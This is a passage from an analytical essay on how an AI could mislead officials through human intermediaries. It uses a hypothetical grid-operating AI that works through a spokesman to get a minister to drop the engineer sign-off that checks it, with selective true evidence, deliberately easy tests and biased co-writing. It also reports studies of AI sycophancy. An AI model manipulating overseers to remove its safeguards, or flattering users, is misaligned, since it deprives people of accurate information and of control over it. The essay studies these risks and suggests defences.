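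His manner can also mislead her in the other direction. A spokesman embarrassed about using a chatbot may become evasive when she asks about his sources, even though the briefing is complete and accurate. His evasiveness comes from what he is hiding, which may have nothing to do with whether the rule is useful.

A sincere spokesman suits a deceptive AI better than a skilled liar does, because he has nothing to hide. The minister would do better to ask him how he knows something than whether he believes it. If he can only answer that the list came from the system and every entry checked out, he can't vouch for anything beyond that.

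### What models of intermediaries predict

Perhaps the official could protect herself by knowing the bias of each person in the chain. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", in which messages cost nothing to send and the receiver cannot verify them. In Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Hierarchical cheap talk* (2013), the sender can reach the final receiver only through a chain of intermediaries, and everyone in the chain may want to influence her decision.

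To apply the model to the grid, suppose the harm done by the sign-off rule lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The minister wants to loosen the rule by an amount equal to the harm. The AI knows the harm but wants her to loosen the rule by 0.1 more than that. A party's bias is the difference between what it wants and what the minister would want if she were fully informed.

In an example from Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011), a sender with a bias of 0.1 can credibly tell the receiver whether the true value is below or above 0.3. If the AI is the sender and reports low harm, the minister loosens the rule by 0.15, the average of the values below 0.3. If it reports high harm, she loosens it by 0.65. But if the AI must go through a spokesman with a bias of 0.8, he always reports high harm, because he would rather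 she chose 0.65 than 0.15 even when the harm is low. She knows this and ignores him, so the AI's information is lost.

Ambrus and colleagues find that intermediaries cannot make communication more informative than direct talk when everyone in the chain follows a fixed rule for what to say. The more biased an intermediary is, the fewer outcomes the chain can support, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

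An intermediary can improve communication if he is somewhat unpredictable. Suppose the AI has a bias of 0.3. If it briefed the minister directly, it would report high harm whatever the truth, and she would ignore it and choose 0.5. Now put a slightly cautious spokesman between them, who wants her to loosen the rule by 0.1 less than she would. The formulas in the appendix allow the following arrangement:

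- The AI reports low harm when the true value is below 0.2, and high harm otherwise.
- The spokesman always passes on a report of low harm, but he changes a report of high harm to low three times in eight.
- The minister loosens the rule by 0.4 when she hears "low" and by 0.6 when she hears "high".

The AI now has a reason to admit that the harm is low, because the official knows that some reports of low harm started out as high and responds less strongly to them. When the true harm is close to zero, the AI wants her to choose about 0.3, so it prefers 0.4 to 0.6. If the spokesman always passed its reports on faithfully, an admission would lead her to loosen the rule by only 0.1, and the AI would exaggerate whenever the true harm was between 0.05 and 0.2. A report of low harm would then mean that the harm was below 0.05, so she would loosen the rule even less, and the AI would stop making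 such reports. The spokesman reduces her average squared error by only 12%, but she would have gained nothing from direct talk.

This can work even if the spokesman does not choose at random. Ambrus and colleagues show that his behaviour can look random to the others if they are slightly unsure how biased he is.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that communicating through a mediator can help. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, found that people talking directly drifted towards sending the same message whatever they knew, while those using a mediator drifted towards messages that revealed what they knew. Payoffs were moderately higher with mediated talk, but senders consistently communicated less through the mediator than the theory predicted.

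Using two intermediaries side by side can also improve communication. In the earlier example, the spokesman with a bias of 0.8 blocked the AI's information. The appendix shows that two equally biased intermediaries can convey it if each hears from the AI and reports to the minister separately. If their reports conflict, the minister assumes that the rule does no harm and leaves it alone. Both intermediaries like that outcome least, so neither gains by changing his report on his own. The arrangement would fail if they agreed to exaggerate together. Even when both report faithfully, matching reports show only that they received the same message from the AI, not that the message was true.

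*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* describes a related model in which the sender has to persuade each intermediary before reaching the receiver. The sender could focus on persuading the next person up, or whoever in the hierarchy is hardest to persuade. This suggests that one sceptical engineer among a ministry's intermediaries could force the AI to produce stronger evidence, as long as nobody can go around her.

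In these models, a listener can discount what she hears only because she knows who started the message and roughly what that party wants. The minister in the power-grid case does not know this. If she thinks the spokesman's own staff wrote the briefing, she will correct for the company's bias and not the AI's. The models also treat each person's leanings as fixed, but the AI may change the spokesman's views while he is writing.

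### How writing with an AI can change the writer

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI that helps someone write can change that person's views. The study asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to the other that it was bad. Writers could accept the suggestions word by word or ignore them.

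Independent judges rated each sentence of the posts. People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had an effect of about the same size in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

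Laziness explains only part of this. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more closely, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences still moved towards its view. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt that good arguments gradually won people over, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. They suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing, though the experiment could not establish the mechanism.

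Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. The researchers had deliberately made the assistant very one-sided. They also did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, so they had to compare groups instead of tracking how each person's opinions changed.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two newer experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, on more contentious subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had seen the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had not.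 Participants who accepted none of the suggestions also moved. Yet about three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Warnings did not help, whether participants received them before or after writing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which notices naming a chatbot's tactics greatly reduced its influence. A general warning may do less because writers must still work out which suggestions are slanted, but this is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

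Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that writing with the assistant influenced people more than reading its suggestions as fixed text. If this holds for briefings, the spokesman who drafts one with the AI may be more affected than the minister who reads it. He could start drafting because it is his job and come to sincerely believe the conclusion, defending it as his own and feeling that he had thought it through. The experiments measured views soon after a short writing task, so they don't show how long such a change lasts or whether it would survive an argument with a knowledgeable engineer.

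### Whether an AI label weakens the message

The simplest remedy for concealed AI authorship is to disclose it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether disclosure makes a message less convincing. They used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write arguments for four policies that few Americans had strong views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected factual errors by hand. Each of 1,601 participants read one argument. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

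The arguments raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The increase was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human label.

The experiment cannot rule out a small effect, since the data are compatible with the AI label making a message nearly 3 points less persuasive than the human label did. Among participants who believed their label, the gap was 1.8 points and close to statistical significance. Older people seemed to react more strongly, and their views moved about 3 points less when they thought an AI had written the message. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in *PNAS Nexus*, but the responses date from July 2024, and attitudes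 to AI may have changed since.

Other researchers have found that people tend to rate AI-written news and health messages as less trustworthy than human-written ones. This does not contradict the result, because people's ratings of a political message do not reliably predict how much it persuades them, as Gallegos and colleagues point out. They also suggest that authorship may matter less for a logical, evidence-based message than for a personal story. A briefing built from dates and repair times is evidence-based in this way.

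The AI may gain more from its spokesman than the small effect of a human name on a written argument suggests. The experiment paid strangers to read a message, so they gave it attention whoever the author was. It left out most of what the grid company's spokesman contributes, including his access to the minister, his years of reliable work and his ability to answer her questions in person. It therefore gives little idea of how she would react if the same briefing came directly from the AI.

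The label also gave participants no reason to suspect the author's motives. An "expert AI model" has no obvious stake in whether colleges pay athletes, but the grid AI may have a stake in the sign-off rule. If the company wrote "drafted with AI" at the top of the page, the minister would know how it produced the briefing. She would learn more if the company explained that the engineers are there to stop the same system that chose these nights.

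## Misleading people by choosing which facts they see

Every entry in the spokesman's list of dark nights was true, yet the list left the minister with a false impression of the sign-off rule. This is selective messaging, or shaping what an audience believes by choosing which true or plausible statements it receives. How much the minister should change her mind in response depends on what she knows about how the statements were chosen, and people often give that too little thought.

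### What four good results are worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. If the minister thinks it 30% likely that dropping the rule is safe, the odds are 3:7. To take account of new evidence, she multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if dropping the rule is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if dropping the rule is unsafe:

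odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the grid company has run ten trials in which the AI handled a simulated emergency without an engineer. Each trial has a two-in-three chance of going well if dropping the rule is safe, and a one-in-three chance if it is unsafe, whatever happened in the other trials. A good result therefore doubles the odds that dropping the rule is safe, and a bad result halves them.

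Four trials went well and six went badly. If the minister sees all ten results, she doubles the odds four times and halves them six times, which divides them by four overall. The odds become 3:28, a probability of just under 10%. But if the spokesman brings her only the four good results, and she assumes there were no others, she multiplies the odds by 16. They become 48:7, a probability of about 87%.

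She multiplies correctly, but she treats the four results as if they had reached her by chance, when the AI selected them. Her evidence is that she received a briefing with four good results. How likely that was depends on how the AI chooses what to include, so the same four results can justify very different beliefs.

| What the minister believes about the four good results | Probability that dropping the rule is safe |
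|---|---|
| The company ran no other trials | 87% |
| The company ran ten trials, and the AI shows four good results whenever it has at least four | 49% |
| The company ran twenty trials, and the AI shows four good results whenever it has at least four | 31% |
| The company ran ten trials, and the AI shows every good result | 10% |

In the 49% case, she learns only that at least four of the ten trials went well. That would happen 98% of the time if dropping the rule were safe, but also 44% of the time if it were unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 2 instead of 16. With twenty trials, even an unsafe system would produce at least four good results 94% of the time, so she would learn almost nothing. She needs to know how many trials there were. Checking the four results more carefully would not tell her that, and the spokesman may not know it himself.

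### A test that is too easy

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a minister who understood all this would still not be safe. In its main example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report whatever he finds. The judge knows that he wants a conviction. She starts out thinking the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and she convicts if the probability reaches 50%.

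The same numbers apply to the minister, who thinks there is a 30% chance that dropping the rule is safe and will drop it if her estimate reaches 50%. This time the AI hides nothing. It designs a single safety test, the minister knows exactly how hard the test is, and the company publishes the result.

Of 100 grids like hers, dropping the rule would be safe on 30. With a perfectly accurate test, she would drop it on only those 30. The AI can get her to drop it more often by choosing an easier test, which all 30 safe grids and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. Half of the 60 grids that pass are safe, so a pass raises her belief that dropping the rule is safe to exactly 50%, which is just enough for her to drop it. She then drops the rule on 60 grids, even though she knows that doing so is safe on only 30.

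The AI cannot get her to drop the rule on more than 60 grids. At least half the grids on which she drops it must be safe, or she would keep it, and only 30 grids are safe. If one more unsafe grid passed, she would be just under 50% confident that a passing grid was safe, and she would keep the rule everywhere. Her odds that a grid is safe start at 3:7, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to reach even odds. The AI supplies that ratio by letting every safe grid pass, along with three in seven unsafe ones.

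The test doesn't make the minister right more often. Without it, she would keep the rule on all 100 grids and be right about the 70 unsafe ones. With it, she is right about the 30 safe grids that pass and the 40 unsafe ones that fail, which is still 70. But instead of keeping the rule on 30 grids that don't need it, she now drops it on 30 that do. If she thinks that is the worse mistake, 50% was too low a standard. If she had required 90%, the AI could have won her approval on only 33 grids, and about three of those approvals would have been wrong.

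The AI gains because she faces a yes-or-no choice and a failed test leaves the AI no worse off, since she would have kept the rule anyway. Suppose she could instead end sign-off in a share of regions equal to her confidence, such as 30% of regions when she was 30% sure. An AI that valued every region equally would then gain nothing from the easy test. Averaged over the possible results, her belief must stay at the 30% she started with, so on average she would end sign-off in 30% of regions whatever the test.

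All this depends on the AI committing to a test in advance, the minister knowing which test it chose, and the company reporting the result truthfully. If the AI could secretly repeat a failed test once, unsafe grids would pass about two times in three, and a pass would justify only 39% confidence that the grid is safe. A minister who expected this would ignore passes, so being able to repeat the test would hurt the AI too.

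Kamenica and Gentzkow point to institutions that provide something close to commitment. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish in major journals must register a trial before they enrol anyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partial commitment, where an official body sometimes issues the honest report it promised and sometimes issues whatever its political leader wants, and readers can't tell which they have.

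A sender with less power to commit can gain no more than this, so 60% is a ceiling. But that ceiling holds only if the minister allows for how the AI produced the evidence. If she took selected trial results at face value, two good ones would be enough to raise her belief to 63%. Ten trials would produce at least two good results about 93% of the time.

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which states of the world are possible. An online discussion also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, in which an economist connects the model with persuasive AI, includes the objection that listing every possible state is practically impossible in most cases. "Safe" and "unsafe" drastically simplify the condition of a power grid, which might be safe in an ordinary winter and unsafe during a cyberattack. An AI that helped decide which possibilities the test covered would have another way to influence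 the result.

### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each reached a more hopeful result in 1981, analysing a sender who can withhold facts but cannot lie. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, the sender is a salesman. If the buyer can tell that he is withholding something about his product, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

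Suppose the company must either publish the number of trials that went well, from 0 to 10, or say nothing. The minister at first thinks every number equally likely. If she hears nothing, she guesses 5. A company with 6 or more would do better to publish, so she concludes that a silent company has 5 or fewer and lowers her guess to 2.5. Then companies with 3, 4 or 5 would publish too, and her guess about the silent ones falls to 1. A company with 2 now publishes, then a company with 1, until only a company with 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

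The last row of the table depends on the same scepticism. A minister who knows that there were ten trials, and that the AI shows every good result, can count the six trials it leaves out as failures. She reaches the same 10% she would have reached with the full record, so the AI gains nothing by withholding them.

This is consistent with the result about the easy test. Grossman and Milgrom assume that the evidence exists and ask whether the sender will reveal it, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow let the sender decide what evidence will exist. A sceptical minister can therefore get the company to publish the results it has, but she can't learn from them what a harder test would have found. To find out, she would have to refuse to decide until somebody ran one.

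Milgrom's argument works only if communication takes no time or effort and withholding is detectable, and neither is true of a ministerial briefing. A minister has limited attention, so the spokesman always has an innocent reason for leaving things out. She also doesn't know how many trials there were, so she can't tell whether he has left any out. The argument also requires her to know which answer the sender prefers, because otherwise she can't tell whether the missing facts are more likely to favour the rule or count against it. She doesn't know this if the spokesman is speaking for a hidden principal.

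Tests that sometimes give no clear result also weaken the argument. As *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains, a seller who knows that his product is poor can then stay silent and be mistaken for one whose test was inconclusive. Suppose a test of the grid reveals the truth 80% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive, and the company reports only good results. If the minister hears nothing, she should still think it 8% likely that dropping the rule is safe. If half of all tests were inconclusive, the figure would be 18%. A company with bad news would therefore gain a little by staying silent, and more if it could make its tests less conclusive.

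### Whether people are that sceptical

Experiments suggest that many people aren't sceptical enough even when conditions favour scepticism. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which some participants, the senders, decided whether to disclose private information to others. The senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were too trusting when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average the senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and the more trusting they expected receivers to be, the more they withheld.

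A minister decides only once whether to drop the sign-off rule, so she doesn't get this kind of practice, but the AI gets it from the spokesman's reports on her reactions.

Those receivers may have misjudged the people they were dealing with. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that possibility by having a computer select the evidence and telling participants exactly how it did so. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimates were to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three.

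In one round, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. Participants who saw a 150 first and guessed "above" then saw the other three high numbers. They could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so 70 on average, which gives an estimate of 110. Averaging only the numbers on the screen gives 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their median answer was 110.

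For about 60% of participants, the typical answer was either exactly right or exactly the average of the visible numbers, a split that the median doesn't show. Those who gave the average seem not to have thought about the missing numbers at all, rather than correcting for them too little.

Further versions of the experiment support this reading. In two of them, the missing numbers were equally easy to fill in, because they were always 70 if the participant had guessed "above", but one version had visible numbers that were harder to average. In that version, participants neglected the missing numbers more, even though they spent longer on the task. Reminding participants to think about the numbers they could not see cut the error roughly in half. This suggests that a briefing full of repair times and megawatts would make the minister less likely to wonder what it omitted, and that one line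 saying the list leaves out the engineers' refusals might help more than a long appendix. VoxEU published similar advice on company disclosures, urging policymakers to help customers understand what a company's silence means.

Feedback did not help Enke's participants, although Jin and colleagues found that repeated feedback made people more sceptical. This may be because Enke's participants had only six practice tasks and faced a computer that was not trying to fool them, whereas someone who catches a person withholding bad news may well remember it. Neither experiment tested experienced officials, who have staff and more time. But the minister does not know the selection rule, which Enke's participants knew and had passed a quiz on.

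### How good engineers can make themselves look unnecessary

The minister's evidence can also be selective even if the AI chooses none of it. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 major changes in a year, of which 50 are dangerous, and the engineers stop 45 of those. The company carries out the other 955 changes, and five go wrong, or about one in 200. The spokesman can truthfully report this as the AI's record, although one change in 20 would have gone wrong without the engineers.

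The refused changes were never made, so they added nothing to the accident count. If the engineers had been even better and stopped 49 of the 50, only one change in 951 would have gone wrong, and the AI would have looked safer although its proposals were no better. Anyone who judges the AI by the changes that went ahead will therefore value the engineers less when they do their job better.

*Everyday Econometricians* (2019), an experimental economics paper, found that selection neglect biased people's judgements more when the other decision makers were better informed, as theory predicts. To learn what the engineers contribute, the minister would need the list of refused changes and an estimate of what each would have done. That estimate would be open to dispute, and it might well come from the AI.

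### Several voices with one source

Besides listening to the spokesman, the minister reads a newspaper, gets a summary from her own staff and hears from voters. Suppose each of these four reports alone would double her odds that dropping the rule is safe. If they were independent, together they would multiply her odds by 16 and raise her probability from 30% to 87%. If all four repeat the same briefing, she should count it once, which raises her probability to 46%.

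In Enke and Zimmermann (2019), *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, participants estimated an unknown number and earned more money for better estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable clue. One group saw all four clues. The other group saw A's clue and three messages, which gave the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. This second group knew how the messages were calculated and could work out the original clues, so both groups had the same information.

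In one round, the clues were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives about 9.9, because A's clue then counts for five-eighths of the answer instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten rounds. Most people either corrected fully for the repetition or ignored it almost completely.

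Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the error, since tripling the stakes made participants spend longer on the task but did not improve their answers. Complexity mattered much more. The error essentially disappeared with only two computers and one intermediary, but it was significantly more common when the same two computers' clues arrived through three intermediaries, even though the arithmetic was no harder. When participants worked on both kinds of task and could see how they differed, the vast majority answered correctly. They could do the arithmetic, but many did not notice that they needed to in the more complex setting.

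Double-counting moved these participants' answers too far towards A's clue, but it did not make them too high or too low on average, because A's clue was as likely to be too high as too low. In the round described above, the true number was 10, so the people who double-counted happened to come closer. But if the AI slants the briefing that everyone repeats, double-counting will push the minister in the direction the AI chose.

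The minister also has a harder task than the participants, who had a diagram showing where each message came from. A journalist may not mention that his figures came from the grid company, and a voter may not remember where she read that the rule causes power cuts. The minister should give full weight only to people with evidence of their own, such as an engineer who was on duty that night. But she should not dismiss the rest. A newspaper that checked the company's figures against hospital records has added something, as B, C and D did in the experiment.

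### When selection is fair

Leaving things out can't be wrong in itself, because nobody could brief a minister without doing it. A year of grid operations fills thousands of pages, and the minister has ten minutes. Newspapers are selective too. Enke observes that they cover terror attacks but rarely run a headline about a day without one. Readers do not complain that this is dishonest, although it may lead them to overestimate the danger.

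A fair summary gives each item space according to how much it should affect the official's decision. If one refused change would have blacked out the capital for a week, it might deserve half the page, even if it was one decision among a thousand. A summary in proportion to the record would barely mention it, and so could mislead the official.

A better test of fairness is whether a selection, given what the reader knows about how it was made, leaves her with roughly the beliefs she would have after seeing the whole record. Listing only the four good results fails badly, because it leaves the minister 87% confident when the whole record would leave her 10% confident. The sentence "four of the ten trials went well" passes, and it is shorter than the list. Lack of space is therefore a weaker excuse than it seems, because a summary can often be fair simply by giving the total from which the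 examples come.

This test explains why one-sided advocacy can be acceptable from a known advocate, since listeners can discount what he tells them. So the spokesman could present a one-sided case fairly if he said it was one-sided and the minister then discounted it enough, though the experiments give reason to doubt that she would.

The belief test still misses some cases. The easy safety test passes it because the minister sees the whole result and believes exactly what the evidence supports, but the AI chose that safety test for the result it was likely to give. One can catch this by asking whether the AI would have made the same choice if the facts had pointed the other way. A rule fixed before anyone looks at the data, such as "report the ten longest repairs and the ten most serious refusals", would pass, but a list that includes a night only if a signature caused a delay would fail.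 Another warning sign is a selection that changes with the reader's politics, as a chatbot's advice did in one of AlgorithmWatch's tests.

Neither question is enough alone. A company that always reports the latest month's figures has chosen its rule without regard to the answer, but if that month is July, the minister will learn little about winter emergencies and would be misled even though nobody had steered her. The company could correct this by adding January's figures.

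Honest people may also disagree about what the whole record shows. One engineer may think a refused switch would have caused a disaster, while another thinks it would have been harmless. The belief test can't settle this disagreement, but it can rule out summaries that no reasonable reading of the record supports. If the person compiling the briefing thinks a fact would mislead the minister, he can include it and explain why he gives it little weight, so she can judge both the fact and his reason.

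The minister can't apply either test from the briefing alone, because both require the material that somebody left out. An auditor with the company's records could apply them for her, but the AI runs the grid and may also keep the grid's logs. If an engineer phones a colleague and talks them out of a dangerous switching operation, the AI may have no record of it, so the auditor would have to ask the engineers as well.

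## Why comforting promises are believed

A comforting promise is a reassuring claim about the future that the audience wants to be true and cannot yet check. Suppose the spokesman tells the minister that no home will lose power next winter once the sign-off rule is gone. Because she cares about power cuts, she has a motive to believe him apart from the evidence. She or an auditor could check a claim about last winter against the grid company's records before she decides, but there are no records yet for next winter.

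Like a comforting promise, a forecast is about the future, but it may be unwelcome, and a good one is precise enough to score later. "There is a 5% chance that more than 10,000 homes lose power for over an hour before March" is a forecast. "The lights will stay on" is harder to score, because the spokesman could say afterwards that a brief outage in one town didn't count.

A binding commitment makes somebody pay if the claim turns out false. For example, the company might agree to compensate every household that loses power, which would at least show the minister that it was willing to bet money on its claim. An offer, as in the earlier comparison with threats, proposes an exchange, whereas a spokesman making a comforting promise may only be describing how well the winter will go.

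### Believing what feels better

In most economic models, people gain nothing from a false belief, because only what happens affects them. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) adds that expectations also affect how people feel now. A minister who expects a calm winter sleeps better in October, so she has a reason to think a calm winter likely. The evidence limits her optimism, because a belief is harder to sustain the further it is from what an unbiased expert would think. She becomes more optimistic only until the added comfort is no longer worth the strain of ignoring more evidence.

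With one good and one bad outcome, the model gives a simple rule:

her odds of the good outcome = the expert's odds × e^(θ × d)

Here e is about 2.718, d is how much better the good outcome is for her than the bad one, and θ measures how easily she can bend her beliefs. Caplin and Leahy draw a graph for θ × d = 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If an expert thought it 30% likely that dropping the rule was safe, the minister would then think it 76% likely. If the expert thought it 1% likely, she would think it 7% likely, but if the expert thought it impossible, so would she. Their estimates differ most when the expert's is about 27% and hers is about 73%.

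The pattern doesn't depend on the number 2, which is only an illustration. In the model, wishful thinking is strongest where a lot is at stake, the good outcome is uncertain, and people have little experience. Caplin and Leahy mention planning for retirement and buying a house. Removing a safeguard for the first time seems to fit these conditions too.

When experts disagree, the model can represent a person as choosing which of them to believe, with a penalty that grows as she moves away from the mainstream. An AI might therefore make a hopeful belief easier to hold by supplying one well-argued minority report, even without refuting anyone.

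In this model, the minister doesn't weigh the harm that her mistake could do later. An older model by Akerlof and Dickens, which Caplin and Leahy describe, includes such harm. In it, a worker in a hazardous job plays down the risk of an accident to feel less afraid, but may then go without safety equipment. The sign-off rule is a similar safeguard, but if the minister dropped it, she would get the comfort while everyone on the grid shared the danger.

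Wishful thinkers also prefer to learn the truth later, because they can stay hopeful while they are uncertain. In one of Caplin and Leahy's examples, a task takes 1 unit of effort if a person does it today. If she waits, it is equally likely to take 0.5 or 2 units, an average of 1.25, so she should do it today. A wishful thinker convinces herself that the easier outcome is 82% likely, expects the task to take 0.77 units, and waits. A minister could put off a demanding safety test in the same way.

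In another version of the model, people distort their reading of each new piece of evidence instead of their final belief, then apply Bayes' rule correctly to the misread evidence. The minister could therefore calculate everything about the company's trials correctly and still end up too hopeful, because she had treated each good result as stronger evidence than it was.

Some evidence suggests that professionals think wishfully too. Caplin and Leahy cite a 1990 survey of Japanese firms in which exporters tended to expect the yen to fall further and importers expected it to rise further, the change that would benefit each group. Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao (2026), in *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking*, found that the same financial analysts reacted too little to news when forecasting a company's earnings and too much when forecasting its capital spending. Their model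 of wishful thinking can produce both errors and predicts stronger overreaction in longer-term forecasts, but this doesn't prove that wishful thinking caused the errors.

### Checking bad news harder

People can also end up too hopeful because they check bad news harder than good news. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green, according to Dan Gilbert's account in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The people hoping for green, for whom an unchanged strip was bad news, stared at it much longer before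 accepting the result.

In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence from damning information that they saw one piece at a time, and they could stop once they had made up their minds. People who liked the student kept looking for something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

Checking bad news more carefully than good news is sometimes sensible. Someone who feels healthy has reason to doubt a test result that suggests illness, and a minister who has seen ten quiet winters has reason to question a prediction of disaster. But this explains the judgements about the student less well, because liking someone is poor evidence that he is clever.

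Suppose the minister receives 100 comforting reports and 100 alarming ones, and 30 of each are wrong. Her staff check a random 20% of the comforting reports and 80% of the alarming ones, and a check always catches an error. On average, they catch 6 of the false comforting reports and 24 of the false alarming ones, leaving 24 false comforting reports undetected but only 6 false alarming ones.

If the staff had checked half of each kind, 15 comforting errors and 15 alarming ones would have survived, for the same total of 30. In this example, uneven checking leaves the minister with the same number of mistakes but makes most of them comforting.

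Checking alarming reports more than comforting ones would also mislead the official about whom to trust. Her files would show 24 mistakes by people who had raised an alarm and only 6 by people who had reassured her, although both groups were wrong equally often. If she responded by checking alarms even more, the gap in recorded mistakes would grow. An AI that learned of this habit from the spokesman could put its weakest claims in the comforting reports.

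### How anxiety affects what people see

The people watching the paper strip may have judged it accurately but put off accepting the answer. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the prospect of something bad makes people's judgements less accurate in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in the dangerous direction, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, and an accurate answer could earn money, so participants had good reason to report what they had seen. They were right 72.3% of the time when the patch was harmless and 68.6% when it was dangerous.

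Three online experiments with 1,054 people replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap in accuracy was about 17 percentage points in one and about 4 and 8 points in the other two. Averaged over all four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. In every experiment, the gap was wider when the pattern was harder to read.

Paying people more to be accurate did little to reduce wishful thinking. In three of the experiments, higher bonuses made people try harder but didn't make them more accurate or less wishful, even when the bonus rose from 5p to £10. The exception was a task in which people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. A higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted the dots. The few who always counted showed little of it anyway.

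Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate think harder and attend more carefully to relevant information. The dot task suggests that this reduces wishful thinking only when the extra effort can produce clearer evidence. The minister's staff can count last winter's repairs but not next winter's, so urging her to think carefully about the promise may achieve little unless somebody also finds her something to check.

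Engelmann and colleagues' results also conflict with part of Caplin and Leahy's model, which predicts more distortion when more is at stake. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. The researchers suggest that self-deception may be nearly automatic, limited only by how clear the evidence is. If so, people don't weigh comfort against accuracy, although they often end up with the beliefs they would hold if they did.

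In a fifth experiment, the researchers described the same sums of money to half of 600 people as possible losses and to the other half as possible gains. People facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. People facing gains leaned slightly the other way and were about 5 points better at recognising the pattern that brought them nothing. A promise that homes won't go dark may therefore be easier to believe than a promise of cheaper electricity. But nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade the participants, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Individuals also differed consistently, and some leaned towards pessimism.

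The evidence is less clear on whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people give too little weight to bad news about events in their own future. Shah and colleagues objected in 2016 that ordinary Bayesian updating could explain such results. Engelmann and colleagues recount this dispute and add that the original studies had no experimental variation. Research on how people respond to news about themselves is also mixed.

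A calculation shows why this is hard to settle. Suppose the minister thinks it 30% likely that dropping the rule is safe. Good news that doubles her odds raises her estimate to 46%, a rise of 16 points. Equally strong bad news halves her odds and lowers her estimate to 18%, a fall of 12 points. Her estimate changes more after the good news, even though she treats both pieces of evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers who compared only the sizes of the two changes would wrongly call her biased.

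### AI that tells people what they want to hear

An AI may produce comforting promises without having any aim of its own, through sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on several kinds of personal question. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them.

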